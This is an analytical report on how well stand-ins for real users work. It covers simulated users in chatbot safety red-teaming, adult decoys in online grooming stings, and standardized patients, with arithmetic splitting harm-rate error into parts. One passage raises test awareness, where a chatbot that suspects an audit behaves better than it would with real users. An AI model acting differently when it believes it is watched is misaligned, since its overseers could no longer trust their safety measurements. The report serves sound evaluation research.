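# How well red-teaming with simulated users stands in for real harmful interactions

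## What a stand-in is supposed to measure

Companies and researchers test whether conversational AI systems cause harm, for example by encouraging suicide or helping a stranger deceive a child. The people at risk rarely take part in these tests, because their real conversations are private and it would be unethical to expose a suicidal teenager to an untested system. Testers therefore use a stand-in, which is any person or program that takes the place of a real user, victim or attacker.

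*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, built at the mental-health company Spring Health to check how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. One language model receives a description of an invented person, including age, history and level of suicide risk, and plays that person. The chatbot under test replies for up to 30 turns. Another language model then reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, that clinicians helped to write, such as whether the chatbot missed a sign of risk or failed to ask about it. The answers are turned into ratings on five dimensions, from "best practice" to "high potential for harm". A full run uses 100 invented people with two conversations each and costs about $220. The team also considered having humans play the people at risk, but decided against it because the practice raises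 ethical questions, is expensive and does not scale.

Many recent tests work this way. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20-turn conversations between simulated people and companion chatbots. *DistressBench* (2026) has 718 simulated tasks about suicide and self-harm, nearly all with three user messages or fewer. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, a general tool in which one model simulates both the user and the surroundings, a target model responds, and a third model grades the result. Petri's developers meant it for discovering failures, and researchers have since extended it to measure how often failures occur. A stand-in that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for the other.

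A *decoy* is an adult who poses as a potential victim, usually a child, in a conversation with a real offender (as in police stings) or a real system. A *standardized patient* is a person trained to present the same medical case to many clinicians. The visit is *unannounced* when nobody tells the clinician which visit is the test. A *simulated user* is a language model instructed to play the human side of a conversation. A *red-teamer* is a person or program assigned to make an AI system produce harmful behaviour so that others can find the fault. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes red-teaming by experts, by members of the public and by automated means. The *tested party* is the clinician, suspected offender or AI model that the test measures. The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether a conversation was harmful.

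The *harm rate* is the share of conversations of a stated kind in which the harmful outcome occurs. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it depends not only on the model but also on how the tester elicits harm, what the scoring rule counts, which threat the test covers and how the tester samples cases. The unit scored also matters. VERA-MH rates conversations, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports, for similar tests with simulated users, the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. If each message independently had a 1% chance of breaking policy, a conversation with 20 model messages would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one violation.

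### Four uses

The least demanding use of a stand-in is to show that a failure is possible. One reproducible transcript is enough, provided that a real person could have written the user's side. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) came close to this use in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot, then ran each of the 30 profiles three times against nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The simulated user was instructed to provoke a safety failure and could stop once it judged that it had. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor", which is a fair description of the list of failures they found but not of how often failures occur, because a simulated user told to provoke failures may get them more often than real users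 do.

A *clean result*, a test in which no harmful output appeared, is much weaker evidence that the failure cannot happen. By Kaur's calculation, a model that does harm on one prompt in a thousand still has a 59% chance of producing no failures on 520 prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts does show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57% for prompts drawn in the same way. This helps rule out common harms, since at a true rate of 1% the same test would come out clean only about once in 200 tries.

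Estimating how often a failure happens requires much more. The different kinds of user have to appear in their real proportions, and each has to behave, on average, as the real person would. Hard test cases are not designed to meet these conditions, and OpenAI warns that error rates in its simulated-user tests "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content 5.2% of the time on deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI also had the model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, and forecast a rate of 0.07% in ordinary use. The first rate is more than seventy times the second, though both are for the same model and nominally the same kind of harm.

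Ranking models looks easier, since errors need not disappear if they affect every model alike. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) offers some support for this, noting that Petri's developers found absolute scores unstable across their mix of starting scenarios, while relative scores remained informative. OpenAI also presents its comparison scores as a guide to relative performance. But the sexual-content figures give a reason for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol failed slightly less often than its predecessor GPT-5.5 on the difficult prompts (5.2% against 5.6%), but was forecast to fail more often in ordinary use (0.07% against 0.05%). The difference on the difficult prompts may well be noise, but anyone who had only that ranking would have missed the predicted increase.

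Stand-ins can also supply training data for detectors, programs that flag dangerous conversations. The proportions matter less for this use because developers can rebalance the examples, but variety and surface detail matter more. Early simulated users in VERA-MH wrote grammatical, multi-paragraph messages, put states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. A detector trained on such text could learn to spot the asterisks, score well on other simulated conversations and then fail on conversations with real people. OpenAI faces a related problem when it trains a model on attacks written by other models. Half the prompts in its fixed tests for Astra came from an attacker model that wasn't used to produce the training data, to check whether the resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

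### Splitting the error in a harm rate

Suppose that real users fall into several kinds. Let *w* be the true share of conversations that involve a given kind, and *p* the true harm rate for that kind. Let *v* and *q* be the corresponding share and harm rate in the test. The overall true rate is Σ*wp* and the test shows Σ*vq*. Adding and subtracting Σ*wq* gives:

test rate − true rate = Σ(*v* − *w*)*q* + Σ*w*(*q* − *p*)

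The term Σ(*v* − *w*)*q* is *composition error*, which arises because the test contains kinds of users or cases in different proportions from real life. The term Σ*w*(*q* − *p*) is *behaviour error*, which arises because a stand-in acts differently from a real person of the same kind.

An example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Some users ask for dangerous help directly. Others use hints or a cover story, and the model is worse at catching them.

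| | Direct askers | Indirect askers | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share (*w*) | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| True harm rate (*p*) | 1% | 5% | 4.2% |
| Test share (*v*) | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Test harm rate (*q*) | 1% | 3% | 1.4% |

The test understates the harm rate by 2.8 percentage points. Composition error is 0.6 × 1% − 0.6 × 3%, or −1.2 points, because the test has too many direct askers, whom the model handles well. Behaviour error is 0.8 × (3% − 5%), or −1.6 points, because the simulated indirect askers are easier to catch than real ones. A tester who learned the true shares and reweighted the results would get 2.6%, still 1.6 points too low.

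The split depends partly on which rates weight the difference in shares. Using the true rates *p* instead of the test rates *q* would give −2.4 points for composition and −0.4 for behaviour, with the same total. The version above has the practical advantage that its behaviour term equals the error that remains after reweighting.

The same arithmetic can rank models in the wrong order even when every stand-in behaves exactly as a real user would. Suppose a rival model fails with 3% of direct askers and 2% of indirect ones. Its true harm rate is 2.2%, about half that of the model in the table. In a test with the table's skewed mix of direct and indirect askers, the rival would score 2.8% and the more dangerous model 1.8%. Real models also differ in which users they fail. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that two Grok models performed much like the other chatbots when the simulated user had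 obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse when the user was manic. They warn that leaderboards can mislead unless they specify which users a model fails.

The size of the composition error depends on which population a tester wants to represent. Clinicians working on VERA-MH gave 30% of the simulated users a high suicide risk, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The two figures measure somewhat different things, since many of VERA-MH's at-risk users would never be explicit, but VERA-MH's mix is still clearly very different from that of all ChatGPT users. This is not a flaw in a test of how chatbots treat people at risk. For that purpose, the open question is whether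 the at-risk population divides equally among low, medium and high risk.

The boundary between composition and behaviour also depends on how a tester sorts users into kinds. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to read conversations from an earlier version of VERA-MH and rate how openly each simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The ratings matched the level in the user's instructions only 36.5% of the time, which is close to chance with three levels, although most mismatches were off by a single level. A simulated user that is told to be indirect but asks directly is a behaviour error if "indirect asker" is defined by the instructions. If the term is defined by what the user actually did, the same transcript belongs with the direct askers and the test has a composition error. A tester can use either definition but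 has to apply the same one to the real conversations.

### What the split leaves out

Two further errors can enter *q* even when the stand-in imitates a real user faithfully. One is *test awareness*, in which the tested party recognises or suspects that the interaction is a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real user, which would lower the harm rate for reasons unrelated to the simulated user's share or conduct. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the audit. That is reassuring about open recognition, but less so about suspicion that a chatbot never expressed.

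The judge's mistakes come in once the conversation is over. Bentley and colleagues compared four judge models with the consensus of clinicians on 90 simulated conversations, and the models caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that clinicians had marked as high potential for harm. False alarms roughly offset the misses. In 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians, the judge GPT-4o gave a milder rating 61 times where the clinician saw high potential for harm, and saw it 53 times where the clinician had given a milder rating. That balance depends on how common harm was: clinicians gave the worst rating 24% of the time. If the true figure were 1% and the judge erred at the same rates, it would report about 7%, most of it false alarms. (Some of those alarms may be the clinicians' own errors, since they disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time.)

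A separate problem is *coverage*, which concerns whether a behaviour that occurs in real interactions occurs in the test at all. Weilnhammer and colleagues, for example, did not let their simulated users ask outright for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so that any harm would come from the model's conduct and not from an obviously forbidden request. The restriction is sensible for their purpose, but it means their 810 conversations contain no information about how the nine chatbots handle such requests.

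In the formula, a missing kind of user has a test share *v* of zero and no observed *q*. Whatever *q* might have been, the two terms for that kind add up to −*wp*, its entire contribution to real harm. If 1% of real conversations were of the missing kind and the model failed in half of them, the test's estimate would be half a percentage point too low, and no one could tell from its transcripts. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result, however many prompts it rests on, sets no upper limit on harm in real use without some assumption linking the test cases to the real ones. If a test has too few indirect askers, a tester can give more weight to those it has, which is where statistical correction with real cases begins, but this is impossible if the test has none, because there is no rate to adjust.

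## Adults posing as children in online stings

For more than twenty years, adult decoys have posed as children online to catch people who approach minors for sex. Police forces also have records of chats between offenders and real children, so researchers can compare how decoys and children behave.

Most of the public evidence comes from Perverted-Justice, an American non-profit. According to *The Language of Online Child Sexual Groomers* (Kinzel, 2021), its volunteers posed as children in chat rooms from 2004 to 2019 and worked with the police to convict the adults who approached them. The group published the transcripts after the adults were convicted, and Kinzel's copy of the archive contains 622 of them.

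Researchers came to rely on this archive because chats with real victims are hard to obtain. Courts keep them confidential, and in Germany, according to *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021), the law forbids anyone outside a criminal investigation even to obtain logs with sexual content involving children. The ban doesn't cover decoy chats because no child took part in them, but for the same reason they may not be representative of chats with real victims.

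Labelling the chats is also slow. For *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?*, Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2022) spent more than 600 hours labelling the offenders' behaviour in 24 Perverted-Justice chats, or about 25 hours a chat. This gives researchers a strong incentive to reuse data that others have already labelled.

Computer science depends most heavily on sting data. In *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims* (2021), Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz reviewed 32 studies of online grooming, the process by which an adult gains a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually. Half of the studies used real victims' cases and ten used volunteer decoys. But Vogt and colleagues found that in nearly all earlier work on automatic detection, researchers had tested their programs on data from Perverted-Justice.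 A later review, *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), lists 16 studies that used the Perverted-Justice archive and ten that used a benchmark built largely from it; four studies used both. In *Luring as a Proxy* (2026), Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach still used the archive as their only source of grooming chats, while acknowledging that it is outdated.

### What a decoy may and may not do

A decoy's job is to secure an arrest and a conviction. *The DVL in the Details*, Ringenberg's doctoral thesis (2021), explains that decoys and police officers are not allowed to make the first contact, suggest a meeting or start a sexual conversation, but they need the offender to acknowledge talking to a child and say explicitly what they want. Decoys therefore often respond positively to remarks that would normally seem awkward or inappropriate. They also have to find ways to avoid sending sexual images,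 appearing on a webcam or meeting the offender before the police are ready.

These rules constrain some decoys more than others. *Police Posing as Juveniles Online to Catch Sex Offenders* describes a programme of specialised task forces, set up by a federal office, within which many American police decoys work. Perverted-Justice also trained its volunteers, but it published little about the training, and the volunteers worked with minimal oversight.

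Ringenberg and colleagues summarise psychologists' predictions that, because decoys want a quick arrest, their chats should be shorter than those with real children, progress faster and use more pointed language.

### Sixty chats compared

Ringenberg and colleagues tested such predictions on 60 American chats involving convicted offenders. Perverted-Justice volunteers played the child in 20 chats, police officers played the child in another 20, and the other 20 involved real underage victims. An expert and an undergraduate labelled the stages of grooming and 14 tactics in a first batch of chats. Once they agreed more than 80% of the time, the expert labelled the rest alone. The table gives the chat lengths and the six tactics that differed significantly across the groups. Each percentage is the share of chats in which the tactic appeared at least once.

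| | Volunteer decoys | Police decoys | Real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in lines | 1,425 | 257 | 523 |
| Standard deviation of length | 1,112 | 303 | 743 |
| Asking about sexual history | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Testing willingness to do something sexual | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Discussing phone calls | 75% | 25% | 55% |
| Acknowledging the age difference | 95% | 90% | 35% |
| Paying personal compliments | 100% | 83.3% | 65% |
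| Handing the other person control | 100% | 70% | 75% |

The volunteers' chats were almost three times as long as the victims', contrary to the prediction that they would be shorter. The police chats were shorter on average, but this may be because the transcripts rarely covered the whole interaction. Some began partway through, some ended once the officer had enough evidence, and others stopped when the pair moved to a different app. The volunteers' chats differed significantly in length from those of both other groups, but the officers' and victims' chats did not differ significantly from each other.

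Ringenberg and colleagues expected the two kinds of decoy to resemble each other, since both are trained adults pretending to be children, but the two differed. On the willingness tactic, the volunteers' figure is 30 points above the victims' and the police figure is 30 points below. Pooling the two kinds of decoy would give 55%, the same as the victims' figure, even though neither kind matches the victims. Ringenberg and colleagues think that offenders were adapting to the replies, since officers answered questions about willingness vaguely, whereas volunteers and victims responded more positively. Whatever the cause, no single correction for all decoys can work here, because an adjustment that brought the volunteers into line with the victims would push the officers further away.

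With only 20 chats in each group, some of these differences are shaky. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if two groups do not really differ. Applied to the willingness figures, it gives about 0.08 for volunteers against victims and 0.11 for officers against victims, so neither gap is significant on its own by the usual standard of 0.05. What the figures do establish is that the two kinds of decoy differ from each other (17 chats against 5). The evidence on age is stronger. Someone acknowledged the age difference in 19 volunteer chats and 18 police chats but only 7 victim chats, and both gaps are far too large to blame on chance. (The police figure for compliments cannot be a share of 20 chats, so that count probably leaves some out.)

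Length also complicates the comparison, because a tactic has more opportunities to appear in a chat of 1,425 lines than in one of 523. The volunteers have the highest figure for every tactic in the table. But length can't explain why age came up in nearly all the police chats, which were the shortest. Ringenberg and colleagues offer two reasons. Officers bring up age so that the offender will explicitly acknowledge that the solicitation is illegal, and many of the real victims already knew the offender, so neither side needed to ask.

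The first reason is a behaviour error, and the second is a composition error because stings involve only strangers, whereas real cases also involve acquaintances. An Australian sample makes the second reason more plausible. *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* (Powell, Casey and Rouse, 2021) covers 38 chats in which convicted offenders had contacted real children through random friend requests, posts or group chat rooms. These offenders typically asked the child's age, and all of them knew it from the conversation. Part of the gap would probably disappear if researchers compared decoys only with children who met the offender as strangers, although asking someone's age is not quite the same as acknowledging an age difference.

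The annotators also noticed differences they did not count. Decoys of both kinds kept asking offenders what vague remarks and euphemisms meant, and pretended not to understand obvious sexual references. When an offender asked for a picture, decoys tried to find out whether the request was sexual, and sometimes steered it in that direction. They also often asked what would happen at a meeting. Victims seldom did any of this, and in their chats the offender did most of the prompting on sexual topics. Decoy transcripts are therefore probably more explicit than real ones, because decoys get offenders to spell out things a child would not have asked about.

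Decoys also made contrived excuses, such as a parent in the room, homework, a broken camera or family plans, to put off whatever they could not do. Victims rarely did. Victims were more likely than decoys to send images, but they also ended uncomfortable exchanges sooner and in firmer language. Some decoys announced that they were younger than their profile stated. Ringenberg and colleagues found no victim who did this, and it seemed to make offenders suspicious enough to check whether they were talking to the police.

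### Threats and extortion

Decoy chats may differ most from the worst real cases in the use of coercion. Emily Chiang and Tim Grant, forensic linguists at Aston University, analysed one offender's chats with more than 20 real children. According to *Online paedophile tactics exposed in forensic linguistic study* (2018), the university's account of their work, the man was in his early twenties and used 17 false identities. Chiang sorted the messages into 19 "moves", each with its own function in the conversation. One was extortion, in which the offender threatened to circulate images a victim had already sent unless the victim did more. Many victims resisted, but some gave in.

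Chiang and Grant also identified overt persuasion, which is more forceful than the flattery and rapport-building usually associated with grooming. They had found neither extortion nor overt persuasion in the decoy chats they had studied. But they compared only one prolific offender with a small set of decoy transcripts, and the offender might have been unusual.

In *Do Perverted Justice chat logs contain examples of Overt Persuasion* (2018), Schneevogt, Chiang and Grant searched 622 decoy chats for overt persuasion and extortion. They found little overtly persuasive language and no extortion. If the search missed nothing, the rate of extortion in such chats is below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. This limit does not apply to real victims. Estimating the rate among them would require counting cases across many offenders who were talking to children.

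Ringenberg and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between their three groups in either coercion or sexual violence. This is very weak evidence that decoys are adequate. If four of the 20 victim chats had contained extortion and none of the 20 volunteer chats had, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.11, which is not significant. A test on samples this small could easily miss a tactic that offenders used with one in five victims and never with decoys. "Coercion" also covered milder pressure, which could be equally common in all three groups even if extortion occurred in only one.

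Stings can be expected to involve less extortion, because offenders can't threaten to publish an image they don't have, and decoys avoid sending them. Coercion also tends to follow resistance. Chiang found that some victims' refusals provoked more coercive moves, and Powell and colleagues describe the same process across several offenders. In the Australian chats they studied, managing the child's resistance was the second most common kind of move, at 15% of the total, and more than half of these moves came directly after sexual ones. Offenders usually began by apologising, retracting the request or reassuring the child. When that failed, they applied more overt pressure, which could include threats to break off contact or to post images of the child publicly.

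A decoy who gives agreeable answers and invents excuses is unlikely to set off this sequence. Decoys also differ from victims at the other extreme. Chiang found that some children went along with sexual topics or even raised them, but the rules forbid decoys from initiating. The need for evidence also discourages decoys from refusing outright. Decoys therefore probably vary less than children do, and their chats lack the behaviour at both extremes. Collecting more decoy chats under the same rules would not fill these gaps.

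Lykousas and Patsakis (2020) argue in *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* that the Perverted-Justice archive contains almost no offenders who spend little time winning a child over and move on to another if they do not quickly get what they want. Such offenders resemble the largest of the three groups that Powell and colleagues identified in their Australian sample. The 20 offenders in that group, out of 38, asked for images early, sometimes at first contact, and had little interest in meeting. If both descriptions are right, the best-known decoy archive barely contains a type that makes up more than half of the Australian sample.

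The two sets of chats also come from different periods. Powell and colleagues point out that the chat rooms where Perverted-Justice volunteers worked are now rarely used, and that children and adults have moved to messaging with built-in cameras. Cameras make images easier to obtain, which makes extortion easier. Some of the apparent effect of using decoys could therefore be due to the age of the chats. A fair test would compare decoys and children on the same platforms in the same years, which the studies above did not do.

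### The case for decoy chats

One large comparison gives more support to using decoys as stand-ins for children. *Online Child Sexual Grooming Discourse* (Lorenzo-Dus, Evans and Mullineux-Morgan, 2023) applied the same categories of tactics to the whole Perverted-Justice archive and to British police records of offenders talking to real children. *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children's and groomers' talk* (Evans and Lorenzo-Dus, 2025) reports that the main tactics occurred with very similar relative frequency in both.

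This finding is compatible with most of the others. The absence of a rare tactic such as extortion would barely affect a comparison of common ones. The finding may even be compatible with the large gaps in the table above, because Ringenberg and colleagues counted whether a tactic ever appeared in a chat. If offenders used the same mix of tactics with volunteers and with children, but talked to the volunteers for three times as long, more tactics would appear at least once in the volunteers' chats. So the archive may be a reasonable guide to how offenders divide their effort among ordinary tactics, but a poor guide to threats. Chiang similarly limited the criticism, saying that decoy data may be an invalid substitute "at least for some research questions".

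Even if offenders behaved similarly with decoys and children, that would not show that decoys write like children. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus knew of no study that had compared the language of decoys and children in grooming chats. The closest comparison is Virginia Tech's *PJ vs IGDD Datasets*, a short project summary that compares Perverted-Justice chats with private Instagram messages that young people donated to researchers. The team found that the decoys' language was very different from that of real teenagers but very similar to that of the offenders they were talking to.

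A natural interpretation is that adults pretending to be teenagers still write like adults. But people in conversation also adopt each other's style, and Evans and Lorenzo-Dus note that offenders deliberately mirror how children write. Using the same chat room in the same decade would also make two people sound alike. The summary includes no figures that would help separate these explanations, and it lists the full publication as in preparation.

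The Instagram messages come from a project that Razi, AlSoubai and colleagues (2022) describe in *Instagram Data Donation*. *Calculating Connection vs. Risk* (2025) reports that the project collected 32,055 private conversations from 195 people aged 13 to 21. Participants had to have exchanged direct messages with at least 15 people. They also needed at least two conversations that had made them feel unsafe or uncomfortable, according to *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024). The participants were real young people but not a random sample, and some were already adults. The other person in a risky conversation could also have been a teenager, whereas in a sting it was always an adult offender.

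Chats with real victims are selected in a different way. Every offender in Ringenberg's and Powell's samples had been convicted, and the chats that Evans and Lorenzo-Dus studied came from the British police. A child who blocked the offender after three messages, or never told anyone, is unlikely to appear in any of these samples. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus also left out chats of fewer than 200 words, which removes more brief encounters. Extortion might be overrepresented in such records if threats drive children to seek help, or underrepresented if threats frighten them into silence. The police records therefore show that extortion happens, but can't be used to work out how often.

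Selection matters less for comparing decoys with victims if it works the same way for both. To some extent it does, because Perverted-Justice also published chats only after a conviction. But a sting can produce a conviction without anyone reporting a crime, whereas a real case usually starts with a child, a parent or someone else who notices. For that reason alone, the two routes may bring different offenders to court.

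### What a detector learns from decoys

These differences carry over into programs that try to detect grooming automatically. The standard benchmark, PAN-2012, comes from a text analysis competition. The task was to find the predators in a collection of chats and then the lines most distinctive of their behaviour (PAN, *Sexual Predator Identification 2012*, 2012).

According to Vogt and colleagues, the organisers took the grooming chats from Perverted-Justice and the other chats from IRC, a network of public chat channels, and Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. The organisers included sexual conversations between consenting adults to make the task harder. They split every chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes and removed segments of more than 150 messages. This left about 222,000 segments, of which 2.58% were grooming. Only 142 of the 97,671 users in the training data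 were predators, according to Peersman and colleagues (2012) in *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*.

Programs do extremely well on this benchmark. The usual measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged chats that are grooming) with recall (the share of grooming chats that the program flags). The winner in 2012 scored 0.93 on a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023) reports a later program with an F1 of 0.99.

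Every grooming chat in PAN-2012 involves a decoy and none of the other chats does, so a program could score well by recognising decoys. Repeated clarifying questions and feigned naivety would be strong clues in the benchmark but almost useless in chats with a real child. The program could also rely on the slang of a particular chat room, or on any other difference between chats from Perverted-Justice and those from IRC and Omegle. A high score does not show which of these cues the program has learned.

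The results for the second half of the task, finding the relevant lines, give some reason to suspect that the programs recognised a type of chat without recognising grooming. The best score was only 0.48, and the team that came first at identifying predators scored 0.0002. This evidence is far from conclusive, though, because Peersman and colleagues, who also competed, had no guidelines on which lines counted as grooming.

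Vogt and colleagues point out that the only personal or intimate non-grooming chats in the benchmark come from Omegle, where the participants are strangers. The benchmark thus contains few examples of affectionate conversation between people who know each other well, so a program trained on it may flag harmless chats between couples or close friends.

To study early warnings, Vogt and colleagues combined the non-grooming segments with 497 complete Perverted-Justice chats. Their best program had a recall of 96% and a precision of 82%. It typically flagged the complete chats after 18 messages, though they averaged about 2,000. But decoys often give their age near the beginning, so the program may have been responding more to the decoy's introduction than to anything the offender had done. Vogt and colleagues did not consider their programs ready for real use.

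An experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that decoy chats are easy to tell apart from other text. They trained versions of BERT, a small language model, to distinguish various kinds of manipulative writing from everyday dialogue. The training data included no grooming chats. They then tested the models on 500 long Perverted-Justice chats and 500 long everyday dialogues. When a single suspicious passage was enough to flag a conversation, a version trained on threatening language classified 99% of the conversations correctly, and one trained on games of Mafia, in which players lie about their roles, classified 98% correctly.

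Fan and colleagues conclude that hostile language and distinctive style carry over to grooming, but two of their other results suggest a simpler explanation. Under the same rule, a version trained on persuasive dialogues was right 2% of the time, and one trained on social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) was right 6% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time on a test with two equally common answers, so scores this low mean that both versions had separated the two collections almost perfectly but attached the labels the wrong way round.

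Fan and colleagues noticed the inversion but left it for later work. Both programs had learned about manipulation from synthetic text, and one of the two everyday collections was also synthetic. The programs may have learned to associate tidy, artificial prose with manipulation and messy human chat with normality. If this explanation is right, nearly any difference in surface style is enough to tell these collections apart, and high accuracy is poor evidence that a program has detected grooming.

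Two studies did use real victims' chats. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, trained separate programs on chats with police decoys, volunteer decoys and victims. Each program sorted short passages into three risk levels, defined by how many grooming tactics human annotators had found in them. The volunteers' chats were the hardest to classify, with an overall F1 of about 0.60, compared with 0.68 for victims and 0.71 for police. But when Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, had a program predict a numerical risk score instead, the largest errors were on the most severe passages in victims' chats. They attribute many of the errors on severe passages to indirect language without explicit sexual content.

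Both studies tested each program on the same kind of chat it was trained on. The three kinds differed in difficulty, though not consistently. Neither study shows how well a program trained on decoy chats would work on real victims' chats. A direct test would train one program on decoy chats and another on victims' chats, then run both on new victims' chats mixed with ordinary conversations between teenagers. If the first program missed many more cases than the second, the difference would measure how much worse detection is when a program is trained on decoys.

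Few researchers have the data for such a test. Vogt and colleagues knew of only one detection study that had used real grooming chats, which came from an online game for children, and its data are not public. Companies such as Microsoft and YouTube run their own detectors and have access to much larger datasets, but Vogt and colleagues could not find details of how well those detectors perform.

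## Actors posing as patients

Standardized patients are actors who follow a script designed for measurement, unlike decoys, who improvise under rules meant to secure a conviction. The researchers who send them know in advance what a competent clinician should do. Medical schools have long used standardized patients to examine students, and researchers later began sending them unannounced into ordinary clinics.

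### From script to checklist

Researchers start with a case whose diagnosis they have set in advance. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 3,086 visits about tuberculosis in China, India, Kenya and South Africa. In the basic case, the actor plays a patient who has had a cough for two or three weeks and is consulting someone about it for the first time. The script gives the opening complaint, answers to likely questions and a personal history covering family, money, smoking and drinking. The actor mentions some symptoms, such as night sweats, only if the clinician asks. In some versions, the actor also brings an abnormal chest X-ray or a laboratory report positive for tuberculosis.

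Das, Daniels and colleagues (2022) explain in *Simulated patients and their reality* that asthma patients in the Indian communities where the team worked often say that the top breath is stuck at the top and the bottom breath at the bottom, while people with tuberculosis just say that they get breathless. When playing tuberculosis patients, the actors learned to avoid the asthma phrase because it could have led a clinician towards the wrong diagnosis. They also helped to write their own characters, adding believable names, castes and occupations.

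Most of these actors are healthy local people rather than professionals, and researchers train them for several weeks to play a single case. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (Luck and Peabody, 2002) describes a study in California that did hire professionals. Its 45 actors, about six for each of eight cases, attended five training sessions in groups of three. Part of the training covered observation and recall, since an actor has to keep track of what the clinician does while playing the patient.

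Immediately after the visit, the actor completes a checklist. Luck and Peabody used checklists of 35 to 45 items based on national guidelines, and the actor marked each item as done or not done. For a patient with chronic lung disease, the items included asking about smoking, listening to the lungs and telling the patient to come back if the symptoms got worse. Because the actor both plays the patient and scores the visit, errors can arise in either the acting or the scoring.

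Using actors as patients is expensive. *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews* (Aujla, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites costs of $60 to $150 per visit for an Indian project with about 8,000 visits, and $900 to $1,000 per visit for a South African project with about 400. A full run of VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test with simulated users, costs about $1.10 per conversation.

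### What a known diagnosis makes visible

Real patients' records contain the clinician's diagnosis, which may be wrong. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes a combination of errors seen in Nairobi, in which a clinician mistakes a heart attack for pneumonia, gives no aspirin and prescribes antibiotics. In the clinic's files this could look like properly treated pneumonia. The mistake is obvious only to someone who knows what the patient actually had, and researchers always know which condition an actor is portraying.

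Real patients also choose their clinicians. If the sickest people go to the best-trained doctors, those doctors may have worse results than less competent colleagues. Hospitals try to adjust for this statistically, but the adjustments are disputed and need data that many poorer countries don't have. Sending actors with the same scripted case to every clinician removes the problem.

Studies using this method have found poor care. Kwan and colleagues report that correct-diagnosis rates in several studies were typically below 50%. In the tuberculosis studies, the share of clinicians who ordered an appropriate test in the basic case ranged from 4% in informal private clinics in Patna, India, to 90% in Chinese county hospitals, although the 90% figure is based on only 21 visits. Clinicians gave or prescribed medicine in 83% of visits.

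Ignorance explains only part of this. In Delhi and rural China, researchers returned to the same clinicians some weeks later and asked how they would treat a hypothetical patient with the same symptoms as the actor. The share recommending a chest X-ray or sputum test was higher than it had been with the actor, by 62 percentage points in Delhi and 47 in China. Researchers call this difference between what clinicians know and what they do the *know-do gap*.

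Two differences between the hypothetical case and the actor's visit could explain some of the gap, but probably not gaps as large as 47 and 62 points. The hypothetical patient is ill by stipulation, whereas the actor is healthy, and the clinician knows that the hypothetical case is a test. Clinicians also had a financial motive for some of their choices. In Beijing, where hospital doctors received a share of the pharmacy's sales, researchers sent actors posing as patients with a viral sore throat, for which antibiotics are useless. When the actors indicated that they would buy their medicine elsewhere, the share of visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription fell from 85% to 14%.

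The Beijing result shows that actors are most useful for comparing conditions. If they looked too healthy or told their story too neatly, they would have done so in both halves of the experiment, so this probably doesn't explain the 71-point difference. The 85% figure is less reliable, because real patients with worse throats or a different manner might have received antibiotics more or less often.

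### What the recordings checked

Researchers can trust the checklists only if actors report visits accurately. Luck and Peabody tested this in four primary care clinics in California. Of 163 eligible physicians, 144 agreed to receive unannounced actors at some point over two academic years. The actors carried hidden digital recorders, and 40 visits, each by a different actor, produced usable recordings. A trained reviewer of medical records then completed the same checklist from the transcripts.

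Actor and reviewer agreed on 91% of 1,258 items. Kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. The actors recorded 95% of the things the physician had done according to the transcript, and correctly left blank 85% of the items the physician had not done.

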